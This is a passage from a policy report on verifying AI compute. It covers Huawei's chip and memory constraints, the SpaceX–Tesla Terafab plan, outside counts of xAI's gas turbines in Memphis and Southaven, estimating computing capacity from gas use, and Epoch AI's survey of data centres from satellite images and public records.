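Huawei's design choices suggest that they do. It made the 950's dies smaller, probably to get more working chips from SMIC's process, and gave half its planned output slower memory. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought its chip schedule forward in September 2026 while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026. They also note that during trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools.

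Huawei would still face these limits if it owned fabs. Its fabs would need the same restricted tools as SMIC's, and its processors would need the same memory. CXMT's expansion also depends on access to advanced tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

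Critics of the controls can point to how quickly Huawei has built up its own supply. Patel and colleagues say its spending on chipmaking tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei also gained customers because of the controls. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers who use Ascend chips to help Huawei improve its software, much as American developers have helped Nvidia.

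If the controls did speed this up, they reduced Washington's future influence, because it can threaten to cut Huawei off from TSMC or Samsung only while Huawei depends on them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can feasibly track new AI chips because their production is so concentrated. A separate Chinese supply chain would make tracking harder, both in China and abroad. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chips from wholly Chinese suppliers could reach data centres there without an American licence.

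The production figures support the first argument much better than the second. They show that Huawei is short of memory now, but not how much it would have invested without the controls. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and some of the tool purchases were probably stockpiling ahead of further restrictions.

Both arguments could be right over different periods. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its estimated output in 2026. In that scenario, refusing to sell HBM to Huawei would achieve little by 2030, although restrictions on lithography would still limit the performance of each chip.

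The US government has not used all its leverage in the meantime. In 2025, Patel and colleagues urged it to put CXMT on the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before selling the company anything. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the Commerce Department held off on listing CXMT and more than 100 other companies because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

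## Terafab: the SpaceX and Tesla plan to make their own AI chips

SpaceX and Tesla want to build Terafab, a complex in Texas that would make processors and memory chips and package them on one site. Unlike Huawei, the two companies are free to buy from Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung, but Elon Musk, who runs both, expects those suppliers to make too few chips for his plans. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, so Terafab would give an AI developer its own chip manufacturing, the one stage that Google still leaves to other companies.

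SpaceX set Terafab the long-term goal of producing enough computing hardware each year to draw a terawatt of power, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed shortly before selling shares to the public. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, a terawatt would power a billion H100s. SpaceX (2026) told investors on its August earnings call that its own data centres had a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, which is about a seven-hundredth of a terawatt.

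### From two fabs in Austin to Grimes County

Musk announced the project in March 2026 (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). The plan then was for two fabs in Austin (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, published in July by the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, traced the project through county, state and federal records. It reported a cost of roughly $20 billion in March and $25 billion in April, when Intel joined. In May, a public notice in Grimes County, about 70 miles from Houston, put the cost at $55 billion for the initial phases and up to $119 billion in total.

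SpaceX and Tesla formally unveiled the $16.8 billion first phase on 6 August. The May figures cover several phases, so the project has not necessarily shrunk. Hong (2026) pointed out in *Everything's bigger in Texas* that the finished campus would have over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, more than five times the floor area of the world's largest building.

Very little of Terafab exists yet. In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called it a "proposed facility". In November, *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that construction had begun in April at a second Terafab site, on Tesla's factory campus in Austin, but that production would take place in Grimes County. SpaceX's applications for school tax relief suggest that the Grimes County site will stay nearly empty for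 some time. According to capefearadvisors' tabulation, the applications forecast only $40 million of taxable property there in 2026 and $176 million in 2027, then $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. The first of four phases peaks in 2029 and the last in 2037.

SpaceX's contract with Grimes County requires it to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, though the county will accept $4.5 billion, and to create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. SpaceX must also pay $20 million a year from 2027 to 2036 in place of property tax. But it can leave on 30 days' notice. The main penalty is repaying up to three years of abated taxes, which would be almost nothing until there is property to tax. In July, capefearadvisors put the cost of leaving at a single $10 million payment. SpaceX's law firm, Bracewell (2026), confirmed that Texas has also admitted the plant to a tax relief programme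 and awarded it a $30 million grant.

Most of these approvals concern tax. The site also depends on water rights at Gibbons Creek Reservoir. Texas expanded those rights in 2023, before the project had a name. They allow permanent consumption of up to 3.2 billion gallons a year, several times what a large chip plant uses.

The partners have committed to much less. SpaceX's prospectus describes a "general framework" with Tesla and leaves the timeline and spending to later negotiations. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* reported, from SpaceX's list of risks, that neither Tesla nor Intel is obliged to stay. Electrek (2026) found no disclosed financial terms and nothing about who would own the intellectual property.

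SpaceX also warned investors that Terafab might fail altogether. Such warnings are weak evidence that a company doubts its project, because companies publish them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The tax forecasts are better evidence about the schedule, since the state's recommendation lapses if the information in them changes.

Money is a problem only for the later phases. SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, more than the first phase would cost. But $119 billion would exceed all the cash and securities it held in June. Expertise may be harder to get. Neither company has run an advanced fab, and capefearadvisors argues that they need Intel's trained staff as well as its technology. Terafab's first named director, Gary Jiang, whom Tesla hired in June, worked at Intel for seventeen years.

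### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Musk controls SpaceX through a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet network, bought the AI developer xAI and made it a division. Tesla remains a separately listed company with its own shareholders.

TeraFab AI, LLC, a subsidiary of SpaceX alone, applied for the tax relief, and SpaceX owns the site. The applications describe a consortium of "affiliated" companies that includes Tesla but not Intel. Tesla employs the fab's director, but as of early July it had never named Terafab in a securities filing. A regulator with a question about the fab would have to ask SpaceX, though some of the people who knew the answer might work for Tesla.

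SpaceX and Tesla may merge. In October both set up special committees to explore a merger, which Musk called "a good idea" (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). Tesla gave its committee the vaguer task of "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX (Law360, in *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). The companies' quarterly filings showed no agreed terms (EconoTimes (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*), and the committees were still considering the matter on 30 November (Scott (2026), in *Independent Committees Hold The Key*).

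A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would remove a useful set of records. While they are separate listed companies, any chips that SpaceX makes for Tesla's cars must pass from one to the other, presumably for a price, and SpaceX has to disclose significant dealings with a company that its controlling shareholder runs. After a merger, these dealings would be internal transfers. SpaceX has already combined its accounts with xAI's in this way, including for the years before it bought xAI.

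### What SpaceX and Tesla would still buy

TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) describes SpaceX as a company that "contemplates controlling every chokepoint of the AI stack". So far, SpaceX controls the two ends of the chain, data centres and rockets, and buys most of what lies between.

| Stage | Position in late 2026 | Outside supplier | Government that could act |
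|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Own teams for some chips; data-centre chips bought | Nvidia | United States |
| Process technology | Licence planned, no agreement disclosed | Intel, for its 14A process | United States |
| Lithography | To be bought | ASML | Netherlands, or Germany through ASML's optics |
| Memory | Own production planned; bought today | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
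| Fabrication and packaging | Own production planned; bought today inside Nvidia's systems | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Owned, in Tennessee and Mississippi | Nvidia, for the hardware inside | United States, states and localities, through permits |
| Power | Some on-site power today; gas plants planned for Terafab | Turbine makers and gas suppliers | United States and states |
| Launch | Owned | None | United States, through launch licences |

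ASML would be Terafab's hardest supplier to replace. The Dutch government could in principle block ASML's sales to an American company, but that would be a drastic step against an ally. ASML's order book is more useful as an early source of information about chipmaking plans, because chipmakers order its machines years before they process a wafer.

For now, Nvidia could hurt SpaceX faster than any other supplier by refusing to sell to it. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX had "decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA". American export controls do not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Tennessee, so the US government would need some other legal power to block it. Taiwan and South Korea could interrupt the supply of processors and memory, but doing so would badly hurt their own industries.

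Nvidia could keep this position even after Terafab opens. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the fab would make processors for Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and high-power processors for data centres in space. None of these is meant for the clusters that train Grok. SpaceX also expects to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from others, according to its prospectus, quoted in Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*. The division between space and ground may not last, though. Musk also wants to install the computer designed for SpaceX's first AI satellites in ordinary data centres, because he expects it to be simpler and cheaper than a standard rack.

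### Records lost and gained

If Terafab did supply SpaceX's data centres, the clearest loss would be the delivery records that Nvidia and TSMC now keep.

An outside foundry also receives the layout of every chip it makes, so it can tell a large data-centre processor from a car chip. American export rules for foundries rely on this. At Terafab, the designers and the foundry would belong to the same group of companies, and car chips might come off the same production lines as data-centre processors, so a wafer count alone would be as ambiguous as it is for Huawei.

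SpaceX has had to publish much more about its computing since it went public in June. It reports its total capacity and its quarterly spending on AI infrastructure, which was $15.8 billion in the second quarter. It has also disclosed a contract to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per GPU. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. At Google's rate, that would pay for about 150,000 GPUs. Prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, so such an estimate could expose a declaration that left out half the chips, but not one that left out a tenth.

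The two customers can also confirm roughly what they rent. They have no such view of the machines that SpaceX keeps for Grok.

Companies risk lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors, which makes securities filings more reliable than voluntary declarations. But companies choose what to include based on what matters to investors. Morningstar found that an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave the cost per megawatt of its newest clusters, but a later version left it out. One customer supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, yet the company identified it only as "Customer B" (The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*). The final prospectus mentions Terafab 51 times, but only once in the audited accounts. SpaceX has not filed its framework with Tesla as a material contract, so capefearadvisors thinks the company could let the project lapse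 without announcing a decision.

An overseer could learn more about the fab itself from local records. SpaceX must send the county a compliance certificate every year from May 2027. It would also pay some school taxes on about 48% of the plant's value, so officials would have to appraise the plant. Tools account for much of a fab's cost, so a jump in the appraisal would suggest that new tools had arrived. SpaceX has a financial reason to argue for a low figure, so an overseer should treat the appraisal as a minimum.

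Water use should rise as the fab processes more wafers, but the gas power plants and AI facilities that the county agreement also provides for on the campus would probably draw on the same reservoir. The gas plants would supply the campus without a grid connection, so no utility would meter its electricity use. xAI's gas turbines have already raised this problem elsewhere.

The records that SpaceX and the county publish are unusually valuable to foreign governments, which can read them despite having no authority in Texas. Local officials have some control over how much becomes public. The local broadcaster KBTX obtained many of the known documents through more than twenty records requests. In June the county asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold its communications with SpaceX, Tesla and Intel.

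### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX's most ambitious plan is to put data centres in orbit, which would also remove the need for buildings to house them. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum, to operate a million satellites as data centres. They would run on solar power, radiate their heat into space and reach users through Starlink. In June SpaceX expected to launch the first "as early as 2028". By August, Musk had brought this forward to 2027.

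Each of these first satellites would carry a version of Nvidia's NVL72, a computer with 72 GPUs, so they would not need chips from Terafab. A large constellation would need far more chips than SpaceX can now buy, which is the company's main stated reason for building the fab. SpaceX has told investors that orbital data centres rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, as Wang (2026) reported for Reuters.

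A satellite needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and a spectrum licence from the FCC, but no building permit, water supply or grid connection. The US government could refuse either licence or attach conditions. No independent launch company would be involved, because SpaceX uses its own rockets, which have carried more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit each year since 2023.

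Satellites are hard to hide because outsiders track them and publish catalogues, including one by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell that SpaceX cites in its prospectus. To match the 110,000 GPUs it rents to Google, SpaceX would have to launch about 1,500 satellites with 72 GPUs each. An overseer could count the satellites from the ground but could not open one to count its chips or attach a power sensor. Any physical inspection would have to happen before launch, ideally in the satellite factory.

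Existing definitions of a computing cluster also fit satellites badly. Biden's 2023 order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre, so a regulator would have had to decide whether a thousand linked satellites qualified.

A foreign government can refuse to let Starlink operate on its territory, but SpaceX could still use the satellites for customers elsewhere or for its own work.

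### Whether one more fab makes tracking harder

Barnett wants governments to keep chip production concentrated so that they can continue to track new AI chips. Terafab would add another producer, but it would be very easy to find because it would occupy an enormous site with a public tax file and need machines that only ASML sells. An inspectorate that already monitored TSMC's fabs would have one more large plant to visit.

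Terafab would also bring chip production under American jurisdiction. The US government could inspect the Grimes County site on its own authority, whereas it needs Taiwan's cooperation to inspect TSMC's fabs there. China or a European state would be worse off, because it might persuade Taiwan to share TSMC's production figures under an international agreement but would depend on the US government and SpaceX for Terafab's.

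The stronger reason to worry is that Terafab's owner would also use its chips. TSMC makes chips for many competing companies and gains little by hiding one customer's orders. Terafab's output is for Musk's companies, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* says Terafab will meet "the company's future chip needs". If Terafab ever reached a terawatt of chips a year, it would make more than the whole world does now, according to figures from the project's website reported in ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). Chip production would then be highly concentrated, as Barnett wants, but an AI developer would control most of it.

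Barnett's argument therefore applies better to a separate foreign supply chain like Huawei's, or to many small fabs, than to a single plant in Texas. Governments that want to track chips should care at least as much about who owns the fabs as about how many there are.

Governments also have some time to adopt a rule requiring production reports before production starts, since SpaceX forecasts that little equipment will reach Grimes County before 2028. Texas has already awarded its grant, after SpaceX wrote that it would probably move the project to a state such as Arizona if it did not get tax relief. A federal reporting rule would be harder for SpaceX to weaken by threatening to move, because it would apply in every state.

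## xAI's gas turbines: checking a developer that generates its own power

xAI, the AI division of SpaceX, runs its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, at least partly on electricity from its own gas turbines. It still buys the gas, and other companies make the turbines. Since 2024, residents, lawyers and journalists have counted these machines from the ground and the air, because they suspected xAI of running more than it had permits for. Their dispute with the company has left an unusually detailed record of outsiders checking on a developer that generates its own power.

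### Memphis

xAI started installing turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, soon after the local chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by a non-profit law firm that represents community groups there, says that residents noticed them first. In August the Center asked the county health department for the site's permits and learned that there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines.

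On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained aerial photographs of the site and counted 35 turbines. None had a permit, according to the Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. xAI's application covered only the 15 turbines it wanted to keep running for the foreseeable future, so the extra 20 did not contradict it. But days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 were in use. Thermal images from a second flight on 24 April showed more than 30 running.

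In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for. The county approved the other 15 in July. It also decided that companies could run "temporary" turbines without a permit. The Center appealed against both decisions, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

### How a thermal image tells a running turbine from an idle one

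These turbines are essentially jet engines that drive a generator. The exhaust leaves at around 500°C and heats the stack. A surface at that temperature gives off almost 50 times as much radiation as one at 20°C. A thermal camera images the infrared part of this radiation, so a running turbine's stack looks bright, while an idle one looks much like its surroundings. In an ordinary photograph, running and idle turbines can look identical because burning gas makes little visible smoke.

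The PBS documentary *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See* shows the method in use at Stargate, a data centre complex in Abilene, Texas. The site had ten gas turbines on the day of filming, and the drone found one running.

The camera detects heat but does not identify the gases or measure the electricity. A journalist in the film took a bright plume to mean that the turbine was running "full tilt", but many turbines' exhaust is nearly as hot at part load. A turbine that has just shut down also stays warm, and one that starts an hour after the flight does not appear. Thermal images can therefore refute a claim that certain turbines are idle, but they are a poor way to estimate a plant's monthly electricity output.

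### Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. xAI described its plans for gas turbines to the state's environmental regulator, which replied four days later that they needed no permit. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary because each was due to leave within 12 months. The public first heard of them in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

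The regulator knew much more, because xAI's consultant had been emailing it turbine counts. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) later quoted the emails. The consultant confirmed three turbines in August, said in September that there would be 18, and raised the total to 27 in December. Aerial photographs showed 18 on 31 October and at least 27 on 3 January. xAI's figures for Southaven were therefore right for these months, and the dispute was over whether the turbines needed permits.

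It was harder to check which turbines were running. In December the consultant wrote that the first 18 were operational and that the nine new ones would stay off until they had pollution controls. In late January the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site, and its images showed at least 15 turbines running, according to DroneXL (2026). Because 15 is fewer than 18, the count alone could not show whether xAI had started any of the nine new ones. To find out, an observer would have had to match each hot stack to a particular machine. The complaint partly does this for a thermal image from October, which showed nine turbines running. It identifies five as a smaller model and four as a larger one.

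In March 2026 the state gave MZX Tech a permit for 41 turbines, but it didn't cover the turbines already there, and xAI kept adding to that unpermitted set. The NAACP counted 27 turbines in a satellite picture from 7 April and 33 in one from 14 April, according to its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). By June there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

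| Date | Site | Declared to regulators | Permitted | Seen on site | Seen running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 15, in a permit application | 0 | 35 | More than 30 |
| July 2025 | Memphis | 15 | 15 | Unpermitted turbines gone | No count |
| October–November 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 0 | 18 | At least 9 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Southaven | 27, with 18 operational | 0 | At least 27 | At least 15 |
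| March–April 2026 | Southaven | 41 planned, in a permit application | 41, none yet on site | 33 | No count |
| June 2026 | Southaven | No figure published | 41 | 57, from a press report | No count |

### The exemption in court

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which private citizens can enforce in court. The act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

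xAI relied on the state's view that the turbines were mobile. But the federal standard for gas turbines treats one as stationary unless it moves, or is meant to move, while it works, and adds that a stationary turbine may sit on a vehicle "for portability". Those at Southaven weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said in January that even portable turbines needed permits. When reporters asked about Southaven, it referred them to the state.

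In June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case against xAI and have it dismissed, with support from Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer. The EPA joined the effort in July (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). On 19 October the court ruled that the Clean Air Act does not let the government end a citizen's suit unilaterally, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's own request for dismissal. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but held that the state's position did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas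 turbines*).

Neither ruling shut down any turbines. The NAACP has asked for an order to stop the turbines, which would affect xAI far more than a fine. The maximum penalty for each violation is $124,426 a day, or about $45 million a year, which is less than SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

Air permits are one of the few controls that still apply when a developer supplies itself, but county, state and federal officials all declined to require them for the "temporary" turbines. The NAACP could sue only because the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits. A law on AI reporting would need a similar clause to be enforced when regulators won't act. Even then, enforcement could be slow, since the number of turbines at Southaven grew from three to 57 before a judge ruled on whether they were exempt.

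### What a utility would have known

To get the same power from a utility, xAI would have had to request a connection before it built anything. A connection request includes the site's location, how many megawatts it needs and when it needs them. The utility then studies whether its lines and power plants can supply the load, and it can delay the connection or make the customer pay for upgrades. These delays are a major reason developers buy turbines.

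Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity use, often every 15 minutes. The readings are reliable partly because both sides have money at stake, as with a cloud bill. In a shortage, the grid operator can order large customers to use less, which the industry calls curtailment. The utility can also disconnect a site.

All of this is lost if the site has no grid connection, and only the developer's own engineers have meter readings. If the site keeps a connection and generates only some of its power, the utility can see how much the site draws from the grid but may have to guess the rest.

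On-site power generation weakens the monitoring of power consumption as a way to find hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that five would use this method.

### The records that remain

An air permit is the closest substitute for a connection request. The application lists the machines and their expected emissions before construction starts, and in Mississippi the public can comment on it. But the emissions listed are the maximum the plant may emit, which can be far more than it actually emits.

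Nitrogen oxide emissions are also a poor measure of how much electricity a plant generates, because pollution controls remove most of them. The 41 turbines with permits would emit almost 425 tons a year, according to MZX Tech's own modelling, while the NAACP estimates that the 33 without permits could emit about 2,500 tons. Carbon dioxide is a much better measure, because nearly all the carbon in the gas becomes carbon dioxide when burned. An overseer could use continuous carbon dioxide readings from the stacks to calculate how much fuel the plant burned.

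Gas suppliers measure the fuel directly. Interstate pipelines in the United States have to publish the volumes scheduled for delivery at each point, so anyone may be able to spot a plant that takes its gas straight from one. Pipelines that run only within Texas generally do not have to publish this. A supplier can also shut off the gas, which is the closest equivalent to a utility's ability to disconnect a customer.

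Turbine makers know which models they sold and to whom. Turbines are scarce enough that companies order them years ahead, according to PBS, so the makers' order books could give early warning of a new plant. Order books are less reliable for tracking turbines on trailers, which an owner can lease out or move to another state.

The federal government also surveys power plants through the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency. The survey collects the location, capacity and fuel use of generators at plants of one megawatt or more, but its standing instructions cover only plants connected to the grid. They therefore include a data centre that generates its own power and can draw on the grid as a backup, but not one with no grid connection.

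Texas has a similar gap. Its 2025 law on large electricity users, Senate Bill 6, applies to new sites of 75 megawatts or more that are seeking a grid connection. Developers must disclose the sites' backup generators and whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, and the sites must be able to cut their electricity use in an emergency. These rules don't apply if the developer never requests a connection. The site still needs an air permit, but some Texas permits are easy to get. Stargate's first turbines received a simplified permit, which requires no public notice and is also issued to dry cleaners. PBS puts the gas plants under construction in Texas at around 80 gigawatts, with about half of them built solely for data centres and not connected to the grid.

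American policy is pushing more developers to generate their own power. In March 2026 several large technology companies, including xAI, signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power for their data centres, so that households would not have to pay for it. A developer could keep the pledge and stay on the grid by paying for a new plant that feeds it. The government could also extend its survey to plants without a grid connection, which would take developers little work because they already keep the figures.

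### From gas burned to computing capacity

Suppose a pipeline company's records show that a data centre's power plant burned 100 million cubic feet of gas in a day, roughly 85% of what the 27 turbines at Southaven would burn at full output.

A cubic foot of gas contains about 0.304 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the plant took in 30.4 million kilowatt-hours that day, an average of 1,266 megawatts. Small turbines like these turn about a third of that heat into electricity, which gives about 418 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses mean the site needs 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, the computers get 334 megawatts. That is enough to run about 334,000 H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each.

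Each of these assumptions could be wrong, and the errors multiply.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the gas | 1,266 MW | 1,266 MW | 1,266 MW |
| Share turned into electricity | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| Electricity generated | 380 MW | 418 MW | 481 MW |
| Watts supplied per watt at the computers | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Power at the computers | 271 MW | 334 MW | 437 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.25 kW | 1 kW | 0.75 kW |
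| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | 217,000 | 334,000 | 583,000 |

The high estimate is 2.7 times the low one. Most of the gap comes from the last conversion, because newer chips do more work per watt. The low case uses Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100 servers, and the high case is close to what Nvidia's newer racks achieve. An overseer could narrow the range by learning the turbine model, which is usually in the permit file, and the type of chip. A chip that only its designer uses would need separate testing.

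Counting turbines is an even rougher method. xAI's consultant put the capacity of the first 18 at 400.5 megawatts, but the ratings in the NAACP's complaint add up to 366 megawatts at most. The count also doesn't show how much of their capacity the turbines are using. With either method, the overseer has to add any power the site buys from the grid.

An estimate this loose could still be useful. At 34% of their theoretical speed, 334,000 H100s would take about ten days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. At the low estimate, it would take about 16 days. A regulator could therefore tell from one month's gas bill that the developer was able to exceed the threshold, and could ask what it had used the machines for.

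The gas bill, like a cloud provider's billing records, would not show whether the chips had trained a new model or answered users' questions. In Memphis, outsiders disproved a public statement about how many turbines were running, and in Southaven they confirmed the company's count. This is good evidence that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its energy supply without its help. They did not learn what xAI computed with the electricity. They had no reason to try, and a thermal image of an exhaust stack could not have shown it. Finer measurements of electricity use inside the data centre can reveal more about what the chips are doing.

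### Who may look

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so it did not restrict the Center, the NAACP or Floodlight, which are private organisations. It would apply to a federal inspector who flew the same drone, but two Supreme Court cases suggest that the inspector would probably not need a warrant.

*Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) arose after the company refused an inspection of its 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan and the EPA hired a photographer to fly over it. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this was not a search. It reasoned that the open areas of an industrial site were more like an open field than the yard of a house, and that the camera was a type commonly used for making maps. The Court also held that the Clean Air Act authorized the EPA to take such photographs. It left open whether the government would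 need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public could not normally get, such as satellites.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent had pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and found that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court, again by five to four, held that this was a search. Its rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home's interior which the police could otherwise have learned only by going in.

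Turbine stacks stand in the open on industrial land, so their situation is much closer to the one in *Dow*. Thermal drones are also now sold to the public. The legal question would be harder if an agency measured the heat from a data centre's roof or walls to work out what was happening inside. A data centre is not a home, but businesses have some protection indoors, and neither ruling settles the matter. An agency that expected a challenge could get a warrant, or use the Clean Air Act's power to enter a site and demand records.

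Private observers also have to worry about trade secret law. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), the federal appeals court for Texas and Mississippi held that photographers hired to fly over an unfinished chemical plant had used improper means to obtain trade secrets. A developer could try the same argument against a rival that photographed its cooling equipment, but it would have much more trouble persuading a court that the number of turbines in a field was a trade secret.

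A foreign government needs American permission to fly a drone over Mississippi, but it can use satellites and read what American lawyers and journalists publish. In this dispute, the lawyers and journalists published far more than the regulators did.

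## Finding data centres from satellite images and public records

The people who counted xAI's turbines already knew where to look, but an overseer checking whether a developer has declared all its data centres must find any it left out. The research group Epoch AI runs a public survey of AI data centres without the owners' help. The survey now lists 96 sites, whose computers can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts.

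### How the survey works

Most searches start from a company announcement, a news story or another organisation's database, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the survey. These sources often give only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They find other sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

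From above, a data centre is a large, flat-roofed building that could be a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks around it for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are detailed enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roof was built. The researchers need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans.

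Permits can reveal details that satellite images can't show. Diesel backup generators normally need an air permit, and the application gives their number and size. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to how much power the site needs, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name, but the name may not show which company is behind the site. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, gives the example of Wildcat LLC, a holding company for Meta.

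The next step is to estimate power from cooling. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a site needs enough cooling to remove the heat from its computers. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from its type, fans and floor area. The researchers multiply this capacity by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the site's IT power, the most electricity its computers can draw.

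They then divide the IT power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they assume the types its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. This assumption greatly affects the estimate of computing power. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, each of three buildings in Nebraska has 79 megawatts of IT power, but the first holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third 111,000, because Google's chips improved in between. They estimate cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for computing hardware.

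Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where those were available. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

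### One site worked through

The Stargate complex in Abilene has eight similar buildings. Crusoe developed the site, OpenAI uses it and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's total power, including its own models of cooling and chips and direct reports of capacity. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

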